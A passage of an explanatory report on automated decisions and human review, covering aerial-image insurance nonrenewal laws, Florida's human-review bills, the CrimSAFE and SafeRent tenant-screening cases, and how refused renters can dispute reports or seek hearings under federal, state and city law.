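Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, complained that some aerial images used against policyholders "barely identify the structure of the home", let alone the condition of the roof (Pennsylvania Insurance Department, *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages*). California's commissioner, Ricardo Lara, said his department had investigated many complaints in which flawed images led to wrongful cancellations or nonrenewals (quoted in Insurify, *California May Limit How Insurers Can Use Aerial Photos of Policyholders' Homes*). Neither official gave an error rate,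 so the errors could be common or a small share of a very large number of decisions.

States have begun to set limits. Under a Louisiana law of 2024, summarised in Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 151 (SB 242)* (2024), an insurer generally can't cancel or refuse to renew a home policy on the strength of images more than 24 months old. Indiana's law goes further. According to the text in NCOIL's *Indiana Aerial Image Law* (2026), an insurer there has had to do the following since 1 July 2026 if images are its sole reason for refusing to renew:

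- tell the owner how to get copies of the images, which must be less than 24 months old
- provide an appeal process for correcting errors
- allow at least 60 days to fix the problem
- offer a renewal to an owner who proves that the problem is fixed, unless it has an unrelated reason to refuse

Because the rule covers only a "sole reason", an insurer with a second reason may fall outside it. Timing could also be a problem. An Indiana insurer must send a nonrenewal notice at least 60 days before the policy expires (Indiana General Assembly, 2026), and an owner could need all of that time to find a roofer. SB 409, a bill that passed the Georgia Senate, would give the owner 60 days for repairs even if they run past the notice period, according to the Georgia General Assembly text.

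California's AB 1559 would give owners the clearest route to human review. The text in CalMatters' *Residential property insurance images* (2026) would let an owner request an in-person inspection and require the insurer to include the image with its notice. It would generally bar insurers from relying on images more than 180 days old, except those used only to build certain approved risk models, such as those for wildfire. The Assembly passed the bill 77–0 on 14 May 2026, and a Senate committee approved it on 10 June. It was not among the ten bills that Lara's department listed in September as awaiting the governor's signature, but that list covered only bills Lara had sponsored. The bill would take effect in July 2027.

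### Florida's human-review bills

Florida legislators have tried twice to require that a person make any decision to deny or reduce an insurance claim. The first bill, SB 794, died in a Senate committee on 16 June 2025 (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2025). The second, HB 527, passed the House 108–0 on 5 March 2026 and died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). Insurance industry groups had opposed HB 527, while groups representing hospitals and doctors supported it (WUSF, *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*, 2025).

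HB 527 would have required more than a signature. Under the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), the reviewer would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the software, then check the software's output. The insurer would have had to record the date, time and basis of each decision, and who made it. The recorded times might have exposed batch sign-offs like Cigna's.

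The bill defined a "qualified human professional" as someone with authority to adjust or deny the claim, which included adjusters with no engineering knowledge. It also set no minimum time for a review. An adjuster could therefore have complied with the bill and still been wrong about whether wind or water ruined a wall.

### Britain's ombudsman and the missing American data

British policyholders can dispute both the amount of a loss and whether the policy applies through the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free, independent body set up by law. They must first complain to the insurer, which normally has eight weeks to give its final response. They then have six months to refer the case. An investigator gives a view first, and either side can ask for an ombudsman's decision, which binds the insurer if the customer accepts it. A customer who rejects the decision can still go to court.

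The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, taking account of the law and the policy. In a storm claim, it typically asks whether there was a storm, whether the damage is the kind a storm causes, and whether the storm was the main cause. An engineer's report can help answer all three questions. For a written-off car, the ombudsman compares the insurer's offer with several motor-trade valuation guides and expects the insurer to justify paying less than the evidence supports.

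The service also publishes how often it finds for customers, with separate figures for the larger insurers. Like overturn rates in health insurance, these figures leave out everyone who gave up earlier.

American data on home and motor claims are thinner. Home and motor insurers answer mainly to the states, and no federal agency collects counts of their denials and reversals as CMS does for Medicare Advantage. State regulators collect figures on complaints, lawsuits and claims closed without payment, but keep much of the company-level detail confidential. Those figures don't measure how often a reinspection or an appraisal raises an offer that began as a software estimate, or how many owners accept a low offer without questioning it.

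## How a screening report becomes a refused tenancy

Unlike a homeowner disputing an insurer's repair estimate, a rental applicant has no contract yet, and a landlord can refuse the application within minutes. *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (Bryant, 2023) describes in unusual detail what happens between application and refusal. Vanessa Bryant was the federal judge at a ten-day trial in Connecticut about CrimSAFE, a program that screens applicants for criminal records. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, now called SafeRent Solutions, made the program.

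### From application to answer

| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The landlord, long before the application | A rule catches people the landlord didn't have in mind |
| Data entry | On-site staff | A typing mistake |
| Matching | Software | The record belongs to somebody else |
| Filtering or scoring | Software, using the landlord's settings | The software has the wrong offence, date or outcome |
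| Result | Software | Staff see a verdict without the record behind it |
| Answer | On-site staff or a more senior manager | Nobody reads the record |

CrimSAFE sorts offences into 36 categories. For each one, the landlord sets a "lookback period", the number of years a record counts against an applicant. It can be zero to 99 years for a conviction and zero to seven for a charge. According to Wu and colleagues, both defaulted to the maximum, so a landlord who left the settings alone would hold a conviction against an applicant for life.

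Landlords can't change what each category covers. In an earlier ruling in the Connecticut case, the court noted that one category combined vandalism with some traffic accidents, so a landlord couldn't exclude vandals without also excluding some drivers.

On-site staff type in the applicant's name, date of birth and current address. The software searches more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions and produces a report almost instantly. Screening reports typically also include eviction cases and a credit report from one of the three national credit bureaus.

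Some products combine part of this material into a single number. According to the allegations summarised in Kelley (2023), *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800 and draws on credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. The landlord picks the minimum score and can set a middle band in which it accepts people on conditions such as a larger deposit, but it can't see or change how much each factor counts. A landlord with a minimum of 500 therefore can't tell whether an applicant scored 490 because of an eviction or an unpaid credit card.

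The on-site manager may see even less. A Texas lawyer told Wu and colleagues that some landlords' software shows staff only a green "go" or a red "stop-do not lease". A Virginia lawyer described property management software that blocks staff from creating a tenant's account until the screening program has accepted the applicant. With that software, a manager who disagrees with a rejection can't accept the applicant without help from someone higher up.

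### Wrong people and missing outcomes

Many errors begin with matching. In a case against the screening company RealPage, the Federal Trade Commission found matching rules that required an exact match only on the last name and accepted a rough match on the first name, middle name and date of birth. Loose rules like these are riskier for Latino, Asian and Black applicants, because those groups have fewer distinct surnames.

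Other errors come from old data. Screening companies often buy court records in bulk and don't check them again, so they miss it when a court later dismisses a case or seals the file (closes it to the public). An eviction case can also stay on a report after the tenant wins.

Wu and colleagues asked the renters' advocates in their survey which of these problems they had seen.

| Problem | Advocates who had seen it in criminal records | Advocates who had seen it in eviction records |
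|---|---|---|
| Record belonged to someone else | 43% | 47% |
| Sealed or expunged (legally erased) record | 41% | 31% |
| Case dismissed, dropped or decided in the renter's favour | 54% | 81% |
| Arrest or eviction more than seven years old | 50% | 53% |
| Wrongly described offence or case | 26% | 62% |

Seventy-six percent of the advocates had also seen eviction records with a missing or incorrect outcome. These figures, like the survey's figure on ignored disputes, are shares of advocates who had ever seen a problem, not error rates. Some of the entries are also lawful, because federal law lets companies report a charge without a conviction for up to seven years.

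Nobody had rigorously measured the accuracy of tenant screening reports when Wu and colleagues wrote in 2023. Researchers have measured some of the ingredients:

- **Credit reports.** In a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission found that one in five consumers had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. About 5% had errors serious enough to make a loan more expensive.
- **Eviction records.** Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2020), in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, found that on average 22% of state court eviction records were ambiguous about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history.
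- **Criminal records.** Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, compared private background checks with official state records for 101 people in New Jersey. In the checks that federal credit-reporting law regulates, 60% of them had at least one entry that the state's records didn't support.

The New Jersey figure would be far too high for ordinary applicants, because the study recruited people who already had criminal records. The 22% applies to the courts' own files and excludes any mistakes screening companies make when matching those files to people. None of the three studies measured how many refusals a correct report would have prevented.

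### Carmen and Mikhail Arroyo

An accurate record can also lead to a refusal that nobody has thought through. A brain injury in July 2015 left Mikhail Arroyo unable to walk or talk. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home. His mother and court-appointed conservator (legal guardian), Carmen, asked to move to a two-bedroom flat in her building in Windham, Connecticut, so that he could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building and more than 120,000 homes nationwide, required a background check.

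On 26 April the on-site manager entered Mikhail's details. CrimSAFE returned "Accept with Conditions" for his credit and "Record(s) Found" for his criminal history. It also displayed an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and to follow the building's own screening policies. The manager couldn't check whether the records were his, because WinnResidential had set the program to hide them from on-site staff. She told Carmen Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. The formal refusal letter never reached the family.

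The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, from an arrest about a year before the accident. WinnResidential's executives could have looked it up at any time. Carmen Arroyo learned of it only in December 2016, after asking an advocacy group, the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, for help. She sent her son's medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which told her in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn.

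By then she had also complained to Connecticut's human rights commission. WinnResidential answered that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings", but trusted its vendor's results and based its decisions on them. The commission held a hearing on 13 June 2017. Ten days later WinnResidential let Mikhail move in, almost 14 months after refusing him. It then paid $50,000 to settle the complaint and agreed to train its staff in fair housing law.

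Correcting the data wouldn't have helped in April 2016, because the charge really was pending. The manager who delivered the refusal had no way to ask whether a shoplifting charge mattered for a man who could no longer walk.

### Why CoreLogic was not liable

The Arroyos and the Center sued CoreLogic in 2018 under the Fair Housing Act. They argued that CrimSAFE had a "disparate impact", meaning it shut out a larger share of Hispanic and Black applicants without enough justification. Bryant ruled that the Act didn't apply to CoreLogic. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed with her on that point in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), but CoreLogic still won.

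The Act prohibits making housing unavailable because of race or national origin, and it doesn't limit who can be liable, so a screening company can break it. But the plaintiff must prove "proximate cause", a direct relation between what the company did and the harm. Foreseeable harm isn't enough. The judges held that the harm must come at the first step after the company's conduct, and they found that several of WinnResidential's own decisions came in between. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and for how long, who could see the records, what message staff received, and whether to refuse the applicant.

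Carmen Arroyo's lawyers made four arguments against this:

1. *CrimSAFE made housing harder to get, and that should be enough.* The judges replied that any number of things make housing harder to get, and the Act doesn't provide a remedy for all of them.
2. *CoreLogic could have stopped landlords from screening on old records or unproven charges.* Federal law allows CoreLogic to report this information, and the judges wouldn't make it liable for what a landlord might do with it.
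3. *CoreLogic kept the records from the staff who needed them.* By default every user could see the full record, and WinnResidential had switched that off.
4. *WinnResidential was only a conduit.* In employment law, a company can be liable when a biased supervisor steers a manager who doesn't exercise independent judgement (the "cat's paw" theory). The judges held that CoreLogic had supplied accurate information under rules that WinnResidential had chosen for itself.

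The federal government had supported the plaintiffs' argument that the Act covers screening companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023, compares a good screening report to home insurance. Buyers can't get a mortgage without insurance, so courts have held that an insurer can make housing unavailable, even though the lender could waive the requirement. The government wanted the trial court to look at CrimSAFE's practical effect, including how often the landlord departed from its results and how CoreLogic marketed it. In a 2015 sales document, CoreLogic had promised that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff".

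The government also objected to the use of charges that never led to a conviction. On 4 April 2016, three weeks before the Arroyo refusal, the housing department (HUD) had advised landlords that they couldn't justify excluding people for arrests alone. CoreLogic emailed that guidance to its customers on 15 April and told them they were responsible for setting the criteria.

The judges' account of who controlled the settings is hard to dispute, but their view that WinnResidential exercised its own judgement is less convincing, given what WinnResidential told the commission. One of its regional managers testified that he thought CrimSAFE decided who qualified. Bryant discounted this because the manager remembered little of the events and a more senior executive had contradicted him. In Connecticut, New York and Vermont, the states this appeals court covers, a renter refused under settings the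 landlord chose will now usually have to sue the landlord. The ruling leaves more room for a claim against a company that sets the rules itself.

### The advocacy group and the missing seal

The appeal judges also held that the Center lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The Center argued that CrimSAFE had frustrated its mission and forced it to divert staff and money. It relied on *Havens* (1982), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a housing group sue a landlord whose false information had disrupted its counselling service. But in a 2024 case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose something. Five months after the oral argument, the Center tried to withdraw its claim, but the judges refused and ruled on it. Because the Arroyos are Hispanic, nobody else in the case could pursue the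 claim on behalf of Black applicants.

The third dispute was about Mikhail's file, which his mother requested from CoreLogic the day after the refusal. CoreLogic later told her she needed a power of attorney from her son, who lacked the mental capacity to grant one. In November 2016 the company agreed to accept her conservatorship certificate if the copy showed the court's seal. She sent another copy, but the seal still wasn't visible.

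Bryant held that CoreLogic had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act by setting an impossible condition for several months, and awarded $4,000, including $3,000 in punitive damages. The Second Circuit reversed because a consumer is entitled to a file only after providing proper identification, and Carmen Arroyo hadn't done so even after she had clear instructions. She therefore couldn't prove that the earlier condition had kept her from getting the file.

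Her disability claims failed for similar reasons. CoreLogic had a written policy of sending unusual requests to a supervisor, and it had never received another request from a conservator. The judges also thought it reasonable to insist on a visible seal, because the certificate stated that it was invalid without one. But they accepted that the delay could have harmed Mikhail, since his mother might have got the charge dropped sooner if she had seen the file.

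### Louis v. SafeRent

Six days after Bryant ruled for CoreLogic in July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley in Massachusetts let a fair housing claim against the same company go ahead. The plaintiffs included Mary Louis, the voucher holder who lost a flat because of her SafeRent Score. Like the judge in *Huskey*, Kelley was ruling on unproven allegations.

Louis's housing voucher paid about 69% of her rent, but the score did not account for vouchers. On a flat costing $2,000 a month, the housing agency would pay the landlord $1,380 and Louis would owe $620, but her score would be the same as if she owed the full rent. The complaint also alleged that relying on credit history disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. In October 2021, the median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers.

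Louis tried to appeal, offering references from landlords and employers. Metropolitan, the company managing the building, replied that it did "not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome". A different landlord also refused Louis's fellow plaintiff, Monica Douglas, after a SafeRent screening, but she appealed with help from a local housing group and got the flat. The score didn't prevent a landlord from changing its mind, so Metropolitan was probably describing its own policy when it said it could not override the outcome.

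Kelley kept SafeRent in the case because, she wrote in a passage quoted by Wu and colleagues, it had marketed its service "as a means to automate human judgment" while refusing to disclose the algorithm or let landlords alter the factors. CrimSAFE customers chose which records counted, whereas landlords using the SafeRent Score chose only the cut-off. That difference might satisfy even the Second Circuit's test of causation. SafeRent settled before trial, so no court has decided the point in this case.

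Kelley approved the settlement on 20 November 2024. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied wrongdoing. The settlement provided $1.175 million for paying renters and administering the payments, and up to $1.1 million for the renters' lawyers.

The changes to SafeRent's practices may matter more than the settlement money. For five years, SafeRent can't give landlords a SafeRent Score, or an accept/decline recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* reports an exception for a scoring model that civil rights experts have validated as fair.

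Accounts differ on where the ban applies. A press report republished by Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the renters, describes it as nationwide. The firm's own summary, *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, mentions only voucher holders in Massachusetts.

Under the settlement, SafeRent can still score applicants without vouchers and send landlords background information about voucher holders. The settlement also excludes ordinary credit scores from its definition of a tenant screening score, so a landlord could presumably refuse a voucher holder over a credit score, unless another law prevented it. The settlement was with SafeRent alone, so it doesn't require any landlord to hear an appeal.

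### Whether landlords look behind the score

Metropolitan's refusal to reconsider may or may not be typical. In their April 2023 survey, Wu and colleagues asked how much landlords review the underlying data when a report comes with a score or recommendation. They received 253 responses from 35 states and Washington, D.C., and 69% of the respondents were lawyers in legal services or non-profit organisations.

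Of those who answered about private landlords, 46% said the landlords rarely or never reviewed the data, 15% said they sometimes did, and nearly four in ten said they usually or always did. Providers of subsidised housing did somewhat better, with 45% answering "usually" or "always" and 35% "rarely" or "never". Private landlords also seemed less willing to consider personal hardship, which 78% of respondents said they rarely or never took into account, compared with 52% for subsidised housing.

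Advocates can't observe how landlords read screening reports, and some admitted that they knew little about the subject. Only 156 of the 253 surveyed answered the question about private landlords' use of the data. The survey counted advocates rather than landlords or applications, so it can't measure the share of refusals that nobody reviewed.

The landlords in TechEquity's California survey described their decisions more favourably than the advocates did, but they had an obvious reason to claim that they used their own judgement. More than a third still admitted that they didn't, which is probably stronger evidence than anything the advocates reported.

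### Fixed criteria and a housing officer's judgement

Landlords have good reasons to want fixed rules. WinnResidential hid criminal records from its on-site staff because executives feared that leasing commissions would influence the staff's decisions. A uniform rule also gives a landlord an answer when a refused applicant alleges that the landlord treated someone with the same record more kindly. CoreLogic's brochures emphasized this, promising that consistency would improve compliance with fair housing law.

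Filtering rules can also protect applicants. When CoreLogic ran the same pool of applicants through two products, an unfiltered search found a criminal record for 14% of them, while CrimSAFE, which filters the results, reported one for only 6%. The filters kept managers from holding a record against more than half of the applicants who had one.

A rule applied to every applicant can still exclude one group much more often than another, and it can't take account of facts that nobody thought to include. A housing officer with the full file could have considered that Mikhail Arroyo's charge was minor and unproven, and that his disability made a repeat very unlikely. In Louis's case, an officer could have weighed a reliable public payment and 17 years with the same landlord against her old debts.

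The age of a record also matters. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that people who go four to seven years without another conviction are about as likely to offend as people with no record. A landlord could account for this by shortening the lookback period, but it is harder to write a rule for how serious an offence was or what has changed since.

Individual judgement is also risky because an officer can excuse a shoplifting charge for an applicant they like and not for the next one. A sensible system would let the rules approve people automatically and send every likely refusal to a trained reviewer who sees the whole record and earns no commission. Some of CoreLogic's customers had moved in this direction, replacing "Record(s) Found" with "further review" or setting up review boards after HUD issued its guidance. The workload needn't be large. In 2018 WinnResidential's settings flagged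 762 applicants, 2.2% of the total, or about 15 files a week for the whole company.

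## How a refused renter can get a second look

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law that covers credit files and other background reports, lets refused renters see what the screening company holds on them and get mistakes corrected. Federal law doesn't require private landlords to send refusals to a trained reviewer. Applicants for subsidised housing can often get something closer to an appeal, and a few states and cities have created something similar for private renters.

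### Correcting the report

The process starts with the adverse action notice, which a landlord owes the renter if a screening report played any part in the refusal. The landlord must give the screening company's name, address and phone number, and tell the renter that she can get a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days, according to a letter to Congress from the consumer group NCLC (2026). The landlord must also tell her that she can dispute errors. If a credit score contributed, the landlord must give her the score and the main factors behind it on paper or electronically. The landlord can give the rest of the notice by phone, so a renter who gets it that way should write down the company's name.

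The landlord doesn't have to give a reason. Under a separate law, a bank that turns down a credit card application must state its main reasons and can't just say that the customer failed to reach a qualifying score. NCLC points out that the FCRA has no such requirement for landlords. A refused renter may therefore learn which company supplied the report but not whether the problem was an eviction case, an old debt or her income. If the landlord didn't use a screening report, the FCRA doesn't entitle her to a notice.

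Next, the renter asks the company for her file. The company must show her the information it holds, its sources, and who received a report on her in the past year. But the FCRA doesn't require it to disclose "risk scores or predictors", so a renter refused over a low tenant score may receive an accurate file that leaves out the score. The company can also require proper identification first, as Carmen Arroyo found.

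A refused renter can often get the report more quickly by asking the landlord. Under the FCRA, screening companies cannot forbid landlords to share a report with someone they refused because of it. The landlord can still say no, but asking is free, and the landlord's copy is the one used in the decision.

If an entry is wrong, the renter sends the company a dispute, ideally with proof such as the court's own record of how a case ended. The company must then do the following:

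1. Contact the source of the information within five business days.
2. Finish its reinvestigation within 30 days of receiving the dispute, or 45 if the renter sends more relevant information in the meantime.
3. Correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.
4. Send her the results and a revised report within five business days of finishing.

A company that only resells a credit bureau's report can pass a dispute on to the bureau, so it makes sense for the renter to write to the bureau as well. If the company won't change the entry, she can add a short statement of her side. She can also ask the company to send any correction to landlords who received the report in the previous six months.

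The FCRA doesn't require a landlord to hold the flat during a dispute, read the corrected report or reconsider the application. A dispute can also only fix a record that is inaccurate or incomplete, so it can't help someone like Mikhail Arroyo, whose record was correct when the landlord refused him.

### How the dispute compares with the letting

Tessa, a hypothetical renter, applies for a flat at $1,500 a month. Her report lists an eviction case but leaves out that the judge dismissed it. The landlord refuses her on a Monday and has another qualified applicant waiting. In the table, the company's deadlines are the legal limits, and the other dates are assumptions.

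| Day | Tessa's dispute | The flat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She receives the notice and asks the company for her file | The landlord turns to the next applicant |
| 2 | She waits for the file | The next applicant signs a lease |
| 8 | The file arrives and she sees the missing outcome | The new tenant is packing |
| 9 | The company receives her dispute and the court record | |
| 14 | | The new tenant moves in |
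| 16 | Last day for the company to contact its source | |
| 39 | Last day to finish the reinvestigation | |
| 46 | Last day to send her the results | The new tenant has been there for a month |

Every company in this example obeys the law, but Tessa gets her corrected report more than six weeks after the refusal and 44 days after the flat has gone. A company can finish much sooner, since checking one court record may take minutes, but even a three-day reinvestigation would be too late to get her the flat.

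A renter who was refused because of a dismissed court case has the best chance of a second look in the first two days. If she gets the report from the landlord on the day of the refusal, she can look up the case online that evening and send the landlord proof of the dismissal the next morning, before another applicant signs the lease. She should still dispute the entry in the report, because otherwise the next landlord may see it too.

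### Why renters can rarely sue over a missing notice

Tessa at least received a notice. A renter whose landlord never sends one may not know that a company reported on her, and in many courts she can't sue the landlord for not sending it.

This seems to be partly an accident of drafting. In 2003 Congress amended the section of the FCRA that requires adverse action notices. It added a different notice, for borrowers whom lenders offer worse terms, and a sentence barring private lawsuits over any failure to comply with "this section". Consumer lawyers argue that Congress meant the bar to apply only to the new part. But the wording covers the whole section, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, read it literally in *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006). NCLC reports that many courts read the law the same way, and wants Congress to restore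 the right to sue.

That leaves enforcement to government agencies. NCLC also notes that the Federal Reserve, which examines some state banks, ranked violations of the notice rule among the most common it found in 2022. Nobody routinely examines landlords this way, so their compliance may well be worse. That would fit what advocates told Wu and colleagues.

A renter can sue the screening company if it was careless about accuracy or failed to investigate a dispute. For a wilful violation she can claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, and possibly punitive damages. She has to identify the company first, but the application form or the receipt for the screening fee may name it.

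### Hearings in subsidised housing

Applicants for most federally subsidised housing get a reason for the refusal and a second decision, neither of which the FCRA provides. The procedure depends on the kind of subsidy.

| Kind of housing | Who reviews the refusal | What the applicant can present | What the applicant must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers (24 CFR 982.554) | Anyone the housing authority picks, except whoever made or approved the decision and their subordinates | Written or oral objections | A final decision with brief reasons |
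| Public housing (24 CFR 960.208) | Left to the housing authority's policy | Left to the same policy | The basis for the original refusal, and an informal hearing on request |
| Private buildings under a HUD subsidy contract | A member of the owner's staff who had no part in the refusal | A written reply or a meeting, if the applicant responds within 14 days | A written final decision within five business days |

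The first two rows come from federal regulations and the third from a HUD handbook. In all three, the reviewer usually works for the body that refused the applicant, as in an insurer's internal appeal. The voucher rule at least bars a subordinate of the person who made the decision from reviewing it.

Before a housing authority refuses an applicant because of a criminal record, it must give the applicant a copy and a chance to dispute the record's accuracy and relevance. This protection is much stronger than the FCRA process because an applicant can argue that an accurate record shouldn't matter. Public housing authorities must also consider how serious the past conduct was, when it happened and whether anything suggests that the applicant will behave well in future. A reviewer applying that test to Mikhail Arroyo would have had to consider his injury.

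According to CARH, a trade association for affordable rural housing, HUD announced on 26 November 2025 that it had rescinded a 2015 notice on keeping arrest records out of decisions by housing authorities and owners of assisted housing. The right to see and dispute the record comes from the regulations, so it doesn't depend on that notice.

The review applies when the housing authority refuses someone a voucher, but not when a private landlord refuses someone who already has one. Mary Louis already had a voucher, so she could not have used the review to challenge her SafeRent Score. People refused a flat financed only through the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, a large federal programme for building affordable homes, generally have no federal right to a hearing either.

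Delay also matters less in subsidized housing than in the private market, because an applicant who wins a review can usually regain a voucher or a place on a waiting list. A private apartment may be rented to someone else before the review ends.

### Asking for a disability accommodation

The Fair Housing Act requires landlords to make reasonable exceptions to their rules when a disabled person needs one to have an equal opportunity to live somewhere. The exception can apply to a screening rule, and a renter can ask for it after a refusal. For example, someone whose only eviction followed a long hospital stay could ask the landlord to disregard it. The renter could include a clinician's letter explaining how the two are connected, and explain how the rent will be paid now.

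Unlike a data dispute, a request for a disability-related exception goes to the landlord, who can change the decision, and it can succeed even if the report is accurate. The landlord can refuse if the exception would impose an undue burden or if the disability is unrelated to the problem. But ignoring the request is risky because a court may treat a long, unexplained delay as a refusal.

Courts disagree about whether landlords must accommodate money problems that result from a disability. In *Giebeler v. M&B Associates* (2003), a man who had stopped working because of AIDS no longer earned enough to qualify for a flat, and his mother offered to rent it for him. The landlord had a rule against co-signers, but the Ninth Circuit held that it should have considered an exception. In *Salute v. Stratford Greens* (1998), the Second Circuit held that landlords need not take housing subsidies as an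 accommodation, because the tenants' difficulty was poverty, which people without disabilities also face. A request is therefore safest when it ties the disability directly to the item in the report and offers the landlord some other assurance that the rent will be paid.

### Fair housing complaints and the federal retreat

A renter who suspects discrimination can complain to HUD within a year or sue within two. Local groups that belong to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) also handle complaints. These groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). NFHA blames the drop on funding cuts that forced groups to reduce their services, and says HUD refused to share its own data for the first time since the reports began in 1996. More than 55% of the complaints counted in the report concerned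 disability. The counts cover all kinds of housing discrimination, so they can't be used to tell how many people complained about screening.

HUD is now a poor place to take a complaint about a screening rule that applies to every applicant. HUD told its staff in a memo of 16 September 2025 not to use disparate impact and to put their resources into cases with strong evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents*. HUD may still pursue a complaint that a landlord turned down a Black applicant over an old conviction but accepted a white applicant with a similar one. It probably won't pursue a complaint that a minimum credit score shuts out far more Black applicants than white ones.

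The regulation behind those cases, 24 CFR 100.500, appears to still be in force. In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove it and leave the question to the courts. In August HUD (2026) added a proposal to remove disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal money. HUD argued in that proposal that the threat of liability pushes organisations to even out their results by considering race, which the law otherwise forbids. Comments on the addition closed on 9 October, according to *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* (Williams, 2026). HUD doesn't seem to have issued a final rule.

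Removing the regulation wouldn't end these lawsuits, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact. The Title VI change could do more damage to renters in subsidised housing, because the Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. If HUD gives up its power to act, nobody will be able to bring those cases against the housing providers it funds.

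Among federal documents, HUD's 2024 guidance on tenant screening came closest to describing a proper second look. It recommended that landlords write detailed refusal letters, let applicants dispute a record's relevance as well as its accuracy, and drop criteria that don't fit the applicant, such as a minimum income for someone whose voucher will pay the rent. It also recommended that screening companies test their models and make them easier to explain.

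It is unclear whether HUD has formally withdrawn the screening guidance. In November 2025, NCLC's *What States Can Do to Regulate Tenant Screening* reported that HUD had taken it off its website but not formally withdrawn it. HUD has since published two lists of withdrawn documents. The eight in HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) include a companion document on housing advertisements issued the same day, but not the screening guidance. The guidance is also absent from the July list of 13, as reproduced by Williams (2026) in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*. Yet NCLC's letter of August 2026 calls it withdrawn. The guidance never bound landlords, so its status matters mainly to lawyers who want to cite it, and a renter can still use its arguments.

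HUD's 2016 guidance on criminal records, which CoreLogic once emailed to its customers, is clearly no longer in effect. Woll (2025), in *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents*, lists it among documents that no longer express the official view of HUD's lawyers.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including advice to screening companies about sealed records, duplicate entries and cases with no outcome. The FCRA still requires these companies to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy," and a renter can sue if they don't. But she can't point to a current federal document that explains how that requirement applies to a case like Tessa's.

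States may fill some of the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing, remain enforceable (NFHA, 2026). Renters who go to court over a particular flat have reason to act quickly. A judge can order the landlord not to let it while the case continues, but under the Fair Housing Act generally can't undo a lease already signed by a tenant who didn't know about the complaint.

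### States and cities that require a second look

Philadelphia's Renters' Access Act, in force since October 2021, comes close to giving private renters an appeal. A landlord must tell applicants the screening criteria in advance and can't refuse everyone below a certain credit score or everyone with an eviction record. After a refusal, the landlord must give written reasons and a copy of any outside report it relied on. The applicant then has 48 hours to say she will challenge the decision, and seven business days to send evidence of a mistake or of circumstances the landlord should consider. If a larger landlord changes its mind after letting the flat, it must offer her the next comparable one.

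In Philadelphia, Tessa would have the report on day 0 and could send the court record well before day 9. Mary Louis could have submitted her 17-year reference there, and the building's managers could not have told her that they don't accept appeals. The law still lets the landlord decide, and nobody seems to have published how often these requests succeed.

New Jersey's Fair Chance in Housing Act, in force since January 2022, is stricter but covers only criminal records. A landlord must generally make a conditional offer before checking an applicant's record, and can't consider an arrest or charge that didn't lead to a conviction. Most convictions can't be considered after one, four or six years, depending on how serious they were. To withdraw an offer because of a more recent conviction, the landlord must weigh the person's circumstances, explain the decision in writing and let the applicant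 respond with evidence. In December 2025 the state also adopted its own disparate-impact rules, which cover housing, so renters there depend less on HUD.

New York City's Fair Chance for Housing Act took effect in January 2025. It limits the criminal history landlords can consider to felonies from the past five years, misdemeanours from the past three, and sex-offence registrations. The landlord must give the applicant a copy of what it found and at least five business days to correct or explain it. The landlord must then assess the applicant individually before withdrawing an offer. Colorado and California instead tie rights to the use of automated decisions.

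Screening companies may challenge some state laws by arguing that the FCRA overrides them. The CFPB sided with the states in 2022, dropped that position in May 2025 and adopted the opposite one that October. NCLC argues that the new interpretation isn't binding, and cites a 2022 ruling in favour of state laws on what reports can contain, made by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. NCLC also explains that the dispute is about what companies may report. A law about what landlords may consider, or whom they must hear, is much less vulnerable to this challenge. States that want to guarantee a second look would therefore do better to regulate landlords.

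### What landlords object to

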